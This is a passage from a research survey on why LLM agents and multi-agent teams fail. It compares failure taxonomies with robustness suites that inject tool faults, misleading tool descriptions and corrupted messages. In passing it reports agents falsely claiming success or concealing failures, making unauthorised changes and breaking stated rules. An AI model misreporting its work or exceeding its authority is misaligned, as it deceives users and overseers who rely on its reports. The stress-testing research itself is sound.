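A recovery failure means that the group had a chance to correct an error or settle a disagreement but did not. This occurred in nearly all the failed debates, partly because of how the researchers chose them. A group that discusses a question for several rounds and still gives the wrong answer has usually missed a chance to correct itself. The comparison with successful debates is more informative, but the judge knew that the failed debates had failed and labelled the successful ones without knowing the outcome. Small differences therefore mean little, and even the higher rate of communication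 problems in successful debates may come from this difference in labelling.

The largest gap between failed and successful debates was in how often groups kept a wrong interpretation after someone had offered a correction or an alternative, which happened in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Groups agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Poor information sharing, the closest equivalent to MAST's withheld information, appeared in only 29 of the 3,211 failed debates (0.9%). Agents in these debates usually read one another's explanations, so they had few opportunities to withhold information. Another label, for evidence that agents ignored or didn't share, covers 300 debates, some of which may involve the same problem.

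The researchers also tested how many traces one must read to find all these categories. Random samples of 50 failed debates contained every broad category but only 81% of the specific labels on average. That share rose to 92% in samples of 200, 95% in samples of 500, and 99% in samples of 2,000. A taxonomy based on about 150 traces, like MAST, can therefore capture the main patterns but miss rare problems. How many it misses depends on how varied the systems and tasks are.

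Looking only at failed debates understates how often discussion helps. Across the six datasets without programming tasks, the initial majority was right in about 39% of debates and the final answer in about 56%. The groups corrected a wrong majority in 20.7% of debates and abandoned a correct one in 3.6%. Much of the gain came from medical questions, but accuracy also rose in finance, general knowledge and questions that required several facts. In ethics, the groups abandoned a correct majority more often (12.3% of debates) than they corrected a wrong one (3.3%).

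Increasing the number of agents in a debate from three to seven had no significant effect on the failure rate, but larger groups overruled correct minorities more often. Letting the agents retrieve evidence reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required several facts. Groups with retrieval also agreed too early less often, so some apparent failures of discussion may come from a lack of information. The agents in these debates didn't edit shared files or divide up a long task, so the results may not apply to agents that do.

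### Does design matter more than the model?

Cemri and colleagues tried to fix ChatDev by changing how its agents worked together. The original system solved 25.0% of 32 programming tasks. Clearer instructions about the agents' roles and authority raised this to 34.4%. A second version sent the program back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the review comments had been addressed, and it solved 40.6%.

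The model stayed the same, so design can affect success. But the gains were only three and five tasks out of 32, so chance could account for some of the difference. The better version still failed on 19 tasks. The experiment also didn't test a stronger model in the same design, so it can't show that design matters more than the model.

The choice of model can make a large difference. On ITBench, the same type of agent identified an average of 12.4% of true causes with GPT-OSS-120B, 28.6% with Kimi-K2 and 75.5% with Gemini-3-Flash. ITBench and ChatDev involve different tasks and measures, so these figures can't establish whether model or design matters more in general. But they make it hard to claim that agents generally fail because of their design and not their model.

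### One agent or several on the same task

Without relying on labels, experiments can measure how much coordination hurts performance by giving the same task to one agent and to a team. The comparison is fair only if both have similar resources. Otherwise, the team may do better because its members ran more searches or reasoned for longer, not because they worked well together.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 forecasting questions, keeping the model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompts the same. No pairwise difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although a design that pushed agents towards consensus seemed to differ from the rest. The designs still used different amounts of computation. The agents could not search the web, so they had little chance to gather and combine different information, which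 is one of the main reasons to use a team.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, instead gave one agent and five kinds of team the same budget of tokens for reasoning. They also offer a mathematical argument for why a team might do worse. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. If the messages are derived only from C, then

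I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out something useful from the original, but it can't add information about the answer. An ideal agent that sees everything should therefore do at least as well as one that sees only its colleagues' messages.

When agents overlook material in long contexts, as real ones do, the argument no longer guarantees that a single agent has an advantage. A team that filters the material well may do better than one agent that has all of it but uses it poorly. The argument also doesn't cover teams whose members find information that the single agent lacks.

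The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. On questions that require combining several facts, the single agent did best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. With 500 reasoning tokens, for example, a DeepSeek model answered 38.3% of one set of questions correctly alone and 30.3% to 33.2% in the five team designs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception, scoring 60.0% alone and 66.0% in two of the team designs on another set of questions with the same budget. But Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting did not reliably control how much it reasoned, which can make teams look better than they are.

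Teams of agents help more when a task divides naturally into parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team designs in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using the same tools and matched amounts of computation. In financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In a game that required planning steps in order, every team design scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. These are relative changes, so a 70% drop would reduce a success rate from 50% to 15%.

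Adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded in more than about 45% of cases. This could make teams less useful as models improve, at least on tasks of fixed difficulty. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it accounts for just 37% of the variation in performance. Errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and the system only combined their results, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work first.

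The clearest evidence that splitting work between agents lowers success rates comes from programming. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks that each require two new features in the same software project. Either a single agent implemented both features, or two agents implemented one each on separate machines and could message each other. The features were compatible but usually affected overlapping code. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded in only about 25% of tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent.

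Messaging reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. Agents left direct questions unanswered, sent information too late to be useful, and broke promises about what they would change. Some overwrote a partner's work, believing the two versions would merge cleanly. Each agent also saw only its own feature's description, so the pairs had to exchange information that the single agent received at the start.

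The pairs failed about 75% of the time and the single agents about 50%, which suggests that splitting the work caused roughly a third of the pairs' failures. That estimate applies to tasks chosen because the agents' work would overlap. In Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, splitting the work under a coordinator prevented more failures than it caused.

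## What do robustness suites change, and which changes hurt agents most?

Giving the same coding task first to one agent and then to a pair shows how much splitting the work reduces success. Robustness suites make the same kind of comparison for other disturbances. Rewording a request usually reduces success fairly little, and agents often recover from a tool error when they can see it and retry the call. Success falls much more when a tool returns a plausible but false result, or when essential information is missing. But published results for tool faults range from almost no loss to the loss of nine successes in ten.

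### Matched pairs and the loss formula

In the clean version of the jacket task, the customer asks for the same blue jacket in a large, and every tool works. In the perturbed version, researchers might delete the word "blue" or make the catalogue search time out once. They keep everything else the same, including the correct outcome, so they can attribute a difference in results to that change.

The perturbed task must still be solvable, because failure on an impossible task doesn't measure robustness. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to choose what to change and write the edit. If the edit removes necessary information, a simulated user supplies it when the agent asks. Another model then checks that only one thing changed, the goal is the same, the task can still be completed, and it still runs. If the edit fails any check, the first model writes a new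 one.

In one of their pairs, the agent must calculate how much value an acquisition adds for the buyer. The answer is the difference between the buyer's valuation multiple and the multiple it paid, multiplied by the target's operating earnings, or (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million. The perturbed version deletes the 17.1 from notes the agent receives about an earlier conversation, but the figure still appears twice in a slide deck the agent can open. The agent solved the clean version. In the perturbed run, it did not look for the missing number or ask for it, and reported 4.5 × 466 = $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

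If C is the score on the clean tasks and P the score on the perturbed ones, then

relative loss = 100 × (C − P) / C

Some suites report the drop in success rate in percentage points and others report relative loss, which is the drop divided by the clean score, so their headline numbers are often not comparable. Suppose an agent solves 20 of 25 clean tasks (80%) and 15 of the 25 perturbed ones (60%). It loses 20 percentage points, and its relative loss is (80 − 60) / 80 = 25%. A weaker agent that drops from 40% to 30% loses only 10 points, but its relative loss is also 25%.

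*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the ratio P / C, which is 0.75 for both agents. It caps the ratio at 1, so an agent that happens to do better on the perturbed tasks scores the same as one that the change didn't affect. The cap makes averages slightly pessimistic. If chance gives one agent a ratio of 0.95 and another 1.05, the capped average is 0.975, although the perturbation had no effect overall.

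Comparing totals can also hide changes in both directions. In the example, the agent might fail 6 of the 20 tasks it had solved before (30%) and solve 1 of the 5 it had failed, which also gives a total of 15. Some of these switches would happen without any perturbation, because agents' results vary from run to run.

### Rewording and changed formats

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other consists of the 26 customer-service tasks left from τ-bench after earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. In separate runs, the researchers either renamed parts of the tools and changed their data formats, or made tools fail with 20% probability.

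Most models scored close to the maximum under format changes and tool faults, but their sensitivity to paraphrase varied substantially. The researchers find this counterintuitive, since a model that copes with a broken tool might be expected to cope with "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". One possible reason is that an agent sees an error message when a tool fails but gets no such warning when it misreads a request.

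*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined rewording with tool faults in 20 simple tasks, such as booking a meeting or the cheapest flight. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both old by now. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when requests were moderately reworded. Some of the reworded requests also contained irrelevant details or corrected themselves halfway, so the drop isn't due to paraphrase alone. With tool faults added as well, Gemini solved 84.0% of tasks in both of two attempts.

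Rewording did even less harm in *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which tests 21 models on 22 types of perturbation. Typos in requests and paraphrases of requests or tool descriptions lowered each model's score by less than 5 percentage points on average. Because the clean set has only 199 tasks, each model's loss is uncertain by about 7 points, so many of these losses could be zero. The tasks are also short. The model has to choose a tool and fill in its arguments, so a misreading has less chance to matter than in a GAIA task with many steps.

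The high scores don't hold for every kind of format change. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models on single tool calls. The models succeeded in 97.9% of clean cases, but in only 46.0% of cases where the structure of the returned data was disturbed. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

### Misleading tool names and descriptions

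Misleading information about tools caused the largest losses in AgentRobustBench, about 40 points on average. In these tests, the agent chooses between tools with similar names but different advertised costs or response times. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested efficiency, such as one ending in "Budget" or "Fast", even though its description listed a higher cost. Most of the models are small, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but OpenAI's o4-mini also fell by 33 points from a clean score of 71%. Adding a second tool with the same name or a similar function did less harm, typically lowering scores by 10 to 20 points.

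Unhelpful names did less damage than misleading ones. When Zheng and colleagues gave tools unfamiliar names, made their descriptions more abstract, or blurred the difference between similar tools, average success was still 91.8%. The remaining failures seem easy to prevent, at least for one model. GPT-5.4-mini solved 21 of 30 such tasks, and all 30 after they listed a plain alias next to each unfamiliar name.

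Xu and colleagues compared several edits to the tools available to one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description with a false one reduced the model's successes by a net four in 19 tasks, while removing a tool reduced them by one in 19. In one false description, a file-reading tool worked only for certain file types. The counts are too small to settle which edit is worse, but Xu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that an agent notices a missing tool when it tries to call it, but a tool with a false description still runs without an error.

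### Missing, irrelevant and false information

AgentPerturb covers the widest range of information an agent receives. It changes one of four targets: the user's request, the procedures the agent must follow, context carried over from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. It makes three types of change to each target, for 12 combinations, and illustrates them with a programming task.

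| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Leaves out how long to keep cached data | Adds an old request about deployment | Names the wrong branch of the code |
| Procedures | Omits a required approval | Keeps an obsolete review process beside the current one | Says to merge before testing |
| Carried-over context | Drops an error report needed for the diagnosis | Adds discussion of another project | Assigns a setting to the wrong module |
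| Tool description | Hides a required argument | Lists duplicate names for one operation | Gives a name that the server doesn't accept |

Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks in the same harness. APEX-Agents has professional tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks in realistic software applications, graded pass or fail. Each model ran every task once in its clean version and once with each of the 12 changes, for a total of 300 perturbed runs per model on each benchmark.

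| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | Perturbed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean | Perturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
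| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

Every model lost performance on both benchmarks. The average relative loss was larger on Toolathlon, but models lost an average of 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and only 6.6 on Toolathlon, where their initial scores were lower. The relative losses in the last row are calculated from the average scores. Averaging the ten models' own relative losses instead gives 21.6% on APEX-Agents and 29.9% on Toolathlon.

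A good clean score doesn't imply robustness. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same clean score on APEX-Agents, but Qwen lost almost three times as much. Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss on APEX-Agents but a middling one on Toolathlon. More capable models lost somewhat less on average, though the relationship was not statistically significant.

The losses of individual models are uncertain, especially on Toolathlon, where Hunyuan-3-High solved 4 of 25 clean tasks. If it had solved one fewer, its relative loss would have been 31% instead of 48%. The 25 tasks are also those of Toolathlon's 79 for which the researchers could finish all the runs within their computing budget, so they are not a random sample.

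Xu and colleagues had results for only five models across all 12 changes and both benchmarks. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other change. The agent could get the missing information by asking the simulated user, but agents in other experiments seldom asked unless strongly instructed to. On APEX-Agents, several changes were almost equally harmful. False procedures did slightly more damage than any other change, and irrelevant information did more damage on average than missing or false information.

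Carried-over context was not the most harmful target to alter on either benchmark. APEX-Agents has no earlier conversations, so a language model generated a plausible one and then altered it. For Hunyuan-3-High, false context produced the fewest successes for the computation used. Across all 12 changes, Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average than its successful clean runs, although the median barely changed. A few very long runs account for the increase, which would not show up in a suite that counts only successes.

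To see how agents respond to altered information, the researchers read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the clean task and failed the perturbed one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In 13, its first visible error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. The agent did not suspect that its instructions, context or tools were faulty in any of the 30 cases. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents that become suspicious succeed.

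### Why the suites disagree about tool faults

Tool faults barely affected most models in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, and agents in Gupta's tests completed 98.75% of runs in which some calls timed out. But tool errors lowered models' scores in AgentRobustBench by about 30 points. In ToolRobustBench, the success rate fell from 97.9% to 68.8% when faults occurred during execution, and to 45.5% when the tool's output was incomplete, corrupted or confusing.

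The most important difference seems to be whether the agent can tell that something has gone wrong. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) varied this separately from how long the fault lasts, using ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks in which agents chain several tools together. A visible fault returns an error such as "not found", while a silent fault returns a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. A temporary fault disappears when the agent tries again, but a permanent one forces it to use another tool or, if there is none, to stop properly. In some runs, the prompt warned the agent about possible failures.

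| Model | No fault | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

Sonnet's success rate barely fell when it had a warning and the fault was both visible and temporary, which agrees with the high scores in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. Without the warning, it failed nearly every task with a silent fault, even though repeating the call would have returned the right result. The warning raised Gemini's success rate on temporary silent faults from 6.8% to 43.3%, so the model could detect many of these errors but didn't normally check for them.

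How long a fault lasts matters because retrying works well against temporary faults but doesn't help with permanent ones. If each call fails independently with a probability of 20% and a task needs ten successful calls, an agent that never retries has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of finishing. If the agent tries each call up to three times, all three attempts fail only 0.8% of the time, and its chance of finishing rises to 92%.

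*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 57,240 GitHub discussions of MCP servers, then injected faults in the proportions in which people had reported them. In this mix, 91% of faults were permanent. Two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, attempted 25 tasks in three harnesses, and the faults reduced a judge model's average score for task completion from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still finished about 93% of the runs, so most of the damage was to the quality of their answers. Part of the drop probably occurred because some tasks became impossible to complete fully when the only suitable tool never worked. The score fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about games, but by only 19% on unit conversion, where an agent could do the arithmetic itself.

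It is less clear whether larger models handle tool faults better. Iannillo and colleagues found no advantage for the larger gpt-oss model, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. In AgentRobustBench, the 32-billion-parameter versions of two model families lost more to tool errors than the 8-billion versions did. Training may matter as much as size. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate clean examples lost 58 points, while the same model trained by reinforcement learning lost 32. AgentRobustBench tested smaller models, which may partly explain why its results differ from those of Rabanser and colleagues, but much stronger models also failed on silent faults in ToolMaze.

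The number of turns probably explains more of that contrast. In AgentRobustBench, the first tool call always returns an error, and only the model's next response is scored. Zhou and colleagues examined 808 failures by a 3-billion-parameter model on this test. In 53% it made a wrong call, typically the same one with slightly different arguments, and in 47% it made no call and often suggested trying again later. In a longer conversation, the user could ask it to try again immediately. The scoring may also be too strict for some errors. For example, if a service denies access, an agent that stops and tells the user has arguably done the right thing.

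ToolRobustBench is also limited to single calls, and its standard for faults during execution is demanding because the model must correctly report the status, the type of failure, whether a retry makes sense, and the final result. On average, models judged the retry correctly 94.9% of the time but got the final result right only 73.8% of the time. Many of the failures therefore don't mean that the model couldn't respond to an error.

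The lowest success rate in ToolRobustBench was 14.2%, when the tool's output had lost evidence, and it should be read with similar caution. Zheng and colleagues had a person examine 60 of these cases. The person could recover at least part of the answer from the output in 41 of them, but in only 7 of the 20 most severe. Models did worse than the person, so they missed usable evidence, but some of the tests may have been unanswerable.

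A suite can also deliberately make faults harsher. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, repeatedly revised the instructions to their noise generator so that the noise would hurt OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while leaving tasks solvable. They then applied the same noise to 24 models. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61% with disturbed tool results and to 72% with disturbed user messages. On VitaBench, another benchmark of agents that serve users, it fell from 53% to 45% with either kind. Because the noise was designed to be difficult, these losses may be larger than those from typical faults.

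### Faults in messages between agents

When one agent passes its results to another, a damaged message can have the same effect as a faulty tool. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested this on 100 tasks involving websites, office work and programming. A worker agent gathered evidence and passed it on, usually through a verifier, to an agent that made the final decision. The researchers either dropped the request to the worker or interfered with the message carrying the evidence, which they dropped, delayed, corrupted, shortened or replaced with an outdated one. The fault took effect in 15,882 runs, of which 80.2% failed.

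That figure includes runs that would have failed anyway. On tasks they had solved without a fault, teams in a chain or under a supervisor failed about 97% of the time when the fault was introduced. Teams with an extra direct link from the worker to the decision-maker failed 37% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. This advantage was largely a result of the experiment's design, because the extra link carried a copy of the evidence made before the fault. When the fault occurred earlier, before the worker had produced the evidence, the extra link made almost no difference.

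The success criterion was also strict for some tasks. The researchers counted one run with a correct final answer as a failure because the message lacked three required pieces of evidence. The failure rates therefore overstate how often the team would have given a user a wrong answer.

Silent faults were a problem here too. In 76% of the failures caused by shortened messages, nothing signalled an error when the incomplete message arrived. When the message with the evidence never arrived, the team always had an immediate sign of trouble. Whether the team could recover depended mainly on whether it could still get the information. In one comparison of 110 runs in which a tool result was lost on its way to the agents, 74 of the 82 teams that later got the data succeeded, and all 28 teams that didn't get it failed.

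Delays can spread as well. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that delaying a single message between agents in ChatDev by one second lengthened the whole run by 59 seconds on average. The median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few runs account for most of the average. In a simple team of a planner and a coder, the same delay added about 1.3 seconds.

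Resending information works only if the replacement arrives intact. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues gave teams of agents a way to check incoming evidence and request it again. When only the first message was corrupted, this raised the number of successful runs for teams arranged in a chain from 0 to 18 out of 18. All 18 runs still failed when the replacement was corrupted in the same way.

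## Do the changes that suites test match the failures observed?

A robustness suite and a failure taxonomy can rank problems differently, and both rankings can be correct. The suite measures how often agents fail when a particular disturbance occurs, while the taxonomy measures what share of all failures has a particular cause. That share also depends on how often the disturbance occurs.

### From failure rates to failure shares

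If a disturbance occurs in a fraction q of N runs, and a fraction f of those runs fail, then

failures with the disturbance = N × q × f

share of all failures = (N × q × f) / total failures

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks. A tool times out in 20 runs, and 10 of them fail. The request is vague in another 300, and 60 of them fail. The remaining 680 runs have neither problem, and 68 of them fail, for a total of 138 failures. Time-outs would rank as more harmful in a test suite, because half of the affected runs fail, compared with a fifth for vague requests. But an annotator who attributed every failure in an affected run to that run's problem would attribute 7% of all failures to time-outs and 43% to vague requests.

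Some of those runs would have failed anyway. If the runs with vague requests would otherwise have failed 10% of the time, like the undisturbed ones, clearer requests would prevent only 30 of the 60 failures. Suites allow for this by comparing the clean success rate C with the perturbed rate P:

failures caused = N × q × (C − P)

In this example, vague requests cause 300 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 30 failures and time-outs cause 20 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 8.

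*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a simpler version of this formula, multiplying the number of queries by the measured failure probability to get the expected number of safety failures. This estimate works if the test prompts resemble the queries people send. Robustness suites disturb runs on purpose, so multiplying their failure rates by all of a company's runs would count failures from disturbances that never happened.

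*VERSE* (2026) measures f for errors within a run. It inserted 15 kinds of fault into 297 solved runs and replayed them. Of 3,868 insertions, 35.7% turned a success into a failure. The rate was 44% to 50% for faults in tool calls, logic and edits, but only 6.7% for faults in context. Context faults would therefore have to occur about seven times as often as tool-call faults to cause as many failures. With two faults inserted at once, 81.0% of runs failed, so adding up separate estimates can mislead if disturbances tend to occur together.

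The formula counts every failure equally, but a company may care more about a rare fault that charges customers twice than about a common one that wastes a minute.

### What a bug report shows

Suites rarely try to measure q. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a fixed probability of 20%, and Zhou, Yuan and colleagues injected an error into every run of their tool-error tests in AgentRobustBench. Both choices make sense for measuring f, since waiting for natural faults would take too long. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues injected faults into messages between agents partly because many such faults are too rare to study in a live system.

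Zhou, Yuan and colleagues tied each of their 22 perturbations to a public bug report or a published study. This is better than inventing perturbations, but a bug report shows only that a problem occurred at least once. It doesn't give the number of runs without the problem. One report may represent a single user or thousands, and people have little reason to report a bug that someone else has already reported.

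The match between a perturbation and the bug report cited for it can be loose. When the researchers rechecked their sources, they found that two reports they had considered strong evidence described different problems, and they replaced those reports. Four of the 22 perturbations still have no exactly matching bug report.

A test may not reproduce the failure described in the report it is based on, even when the report concerns the right kind of fault. The report behind the time-out test describes how LangChain, an agent framework, by default lets an agent wait forever for a slow tool. In the test, the agent promptly receives a time-out message, which the real agent never got. Another report describes two servers that offered tools with the same name and froze the software. In the test based on it, the software doesn't freeze, and the model has to choose between the two tools.

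Counting faults across many reports gives a better idea of which are more common. Iannillo and colleagues did this for tool servers, then injected faults in the same proportions. But without the number of runs, we can't tell from those proportions whether tools fail in 2% of runs or 20%.

A company could measure q for time-outs from its own logs if it counted successful runs too. For vague requests, the best available figure is the 56% of sampled SWE-chat sessions whose first instruction lacked something necessary. Multiplying that 56% by the losses in HiL-Bench would greatly overstate the harm, because HiL-Bench includes only gaps that agents can't get past without asking.

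### Matching causes to perturbations

The observed shares in the table come from studies that count different things, including critical failures, labels and episodes in coding sessions. The ranges therefore show how much the published figures differ and are not margins of error.

| Cause | Observed shares | Closest perturbation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment fault | Up to 14% of critical failures; 26% of GitHub failures, including changes | Time-outs, error messages, corrupted results | Good, but many tests use only brief faults |
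| Environment change | Not measured separately | Renamed tools, new data formats, revised servers, redesigned websites | Good for visible changes, poor for silent ones |
| Underspecified instruction | 0–33% | Information deleted from the request | Good, but the deleted details are often unusually important |
| Misread intent | 0–27% | Paraphrased request | Weak |
| Context loss | 3–4%, or about a third if all forgotten requirements count | Missing or false information from earlier conversation | Partial |
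| Coordination breakdown | 3–77%, depending on the definition | Lost, delayed or corrupted messages | Partial |
| Misread tool output | 21–34% | None | None |
| Breaking a stated rule | 10–38% | None | None |
| False report of success | 23% of coding episodes | None | None |
| Flawed reasoning, wrong strategy or missing knowledge | 55–90% on hard professional and software tasks | None | None |
| No label of its own | Unknown | Typos, paraphrase, misleading tool descriptions, irrelevant information | None |

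The tests match observed failures best for environment faults, but the faults differ in duration. In Iannillo and colleagues' mix, 91% of reported faults were permanent, whereas an agent in AgentRobustBench can succeed by repeating the call. A failed tool call can also be the agent's fault. Li and colleagues examined 771 GitHub failures in which an agent was acting on its surroundings partway through a task. Something outside the agent caused 61% of them, and the agent caused the other 39%. Injecting an outage tests how agents respond to external problems, but not whether they would have sent a valid request.

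Deleting a fact from earlier in a conversation resembles the context loss caused by a harness writing a poor summary. But in most of the failures Zhu and Yuan report, the fact was still there and the agent didn't use it, which deletion doesn't test. Taxonomies have been slow to include context loss. When Li and colleagues applied their finished taxonomy of 65 types to 69 failures from newer papers, the only failure that didn't fit was a case of "context collapse".

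Tests that inject message faults have a similar limitation. In CooperBench, the messaging worked, but the agents left questions unanswered or broke promises. Dropping a message can show what happens when one agent lacks another's information, but not why an agent ignores information it has received.

Paraphrase tests are only a weak match for the "misread intent" label. They check whether rewording a request changes the outcome, while the label means that the agent misunderstood the wording it was given. A measure that compares success on original and paraphrased requests would give a perfect score to an agent that misreads every version, because its success rate would not change.

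### Failures that happen without a disturbance

Nothing disturbed the task in the jacket example, so a suite would record it as a failure on the clean version. That failure would not be part of the measured loss, which counts only the additional failures in the perturbed version.

These omitted failures can be the great majority. On Toolathlon, the models that Xu and colleagues tested failed 75% of clean tasks on average, and disturbing every run added about 7 failures per 100 runs. When tasks are easier and faults are harsher, such as the silent faults in ToolMaze, the faults can add more failures than occur on clean tasks.

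A suite can measure rule-breaking even if none of its perturbations is designed to cause it. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check whether agents made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped an identity check or let a customer talk them out of a policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation. The researchers left these results out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare but serious violation.

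AgentPerturb alters the procedures an agent must follow, which tests whether the agent copes with a missing, obsolete or false rule. To provoke violations of a correct rule, a suite could instead lengthen the conversation or add irrelevant tools, as Gamage did with formatting rules. It could also compact the conversation.

False reports are harder to provoke on purpose. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), the study of the personal assistant that reported an imaginary crisis at Hugging Face, describes four incidents in which stray error logs or alerts led a model to invent things, including software releases and repair instructions for the computer it ran on. A suite could imitate this by inserting old error messages. Most false reports in coding sessions, however, concern the agent's own work and occur without such messages. To detect them, a suite would have to compare the agent's final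 message with the record of what it did, since testing the finished code doesn't reveal whether the agent admitted or concealed a failure.

Some failures are missing from both lists. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 45% of the failures by the hand-built team in Who&When, the model provider's content filter crashed the run. The harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written, so naming a responsible agent and step can't describe the failure.

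### Disturbances that annotators don't label

An annotator who sees a typo in a request will normally label what the agent did next, perhaps as a misreading or an invalid tool call. The label omits the typo, even if the typo may have caused the failure. Labels omit unusual phrasing too, and an annotator would need to see the run repeated with other wording to know whether the phrasing mattered.

This gap probably matters little for typos, which barely lowered scores in AgentRobustBench. Misleading tool names and descriptions are a bigger worry because they lowered scores the most, and in a trace their effect looks like the agent picking the wrong tool. Tool misuse by the agent is among the most common failures in Li and colleagues' GitHub data, but nobody has established how many of those agents had received a misleading description.

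### Could a perturbation expose the same weakness?

One might object that labels and perturbations don't need to match. Doctors test patients' hearts on treadmills because exercise reveals a problem that can also cause a heart attack at rest. Similarly, a false tool result might reveal that an agent doesn't check what it reads, which might also cause it to misread a correct result.

There is some evidence for this. In nearly all the perturbed failures that Xu and colleagues read, the agent expressed no doubt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports something similar for 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of which nobody had deliberately disturbed. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on it. However, both samples contain only failures. If agents also ignore contrary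 evidence in successful runs, ignoring it may not explain the failures.

Other results suggest that agents don't have one general weakness. Xu and colleagues compared which tasks each of their 12 perturbations affected, after allowing for differences in clean performance. The correlations were moderate, and were stronger between perturbations of the same target (such as two changes to the request) than between perturbations of the same type (such as two deletions). The ten models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated. Chance variation in such small samples would also weaken these relationships.

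Training provides a more direct test, because reducing the weakness should reduce both kinds of failure. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with typos, paraphrases, confusing tool lists and misleading descriptions. Tool errors, which the training data did not include, lowered its success rate by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 points for the same model trained on clean tasks. Different disturbances therefore seem to exploit some of the same weaknesses. But on undisturbed tasks, its success rate was almost the same as that of the model trained on clean tasks, at 64.3% compared with 63.8%.

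The researchers think the training made the model more persistent after an error, which would help little when no error occurs. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because the result comes from one small model, each clean score is uncertain by about 6.5 points, and the training replaced clean examples with perturbed ones, which could have offset a real improvement.

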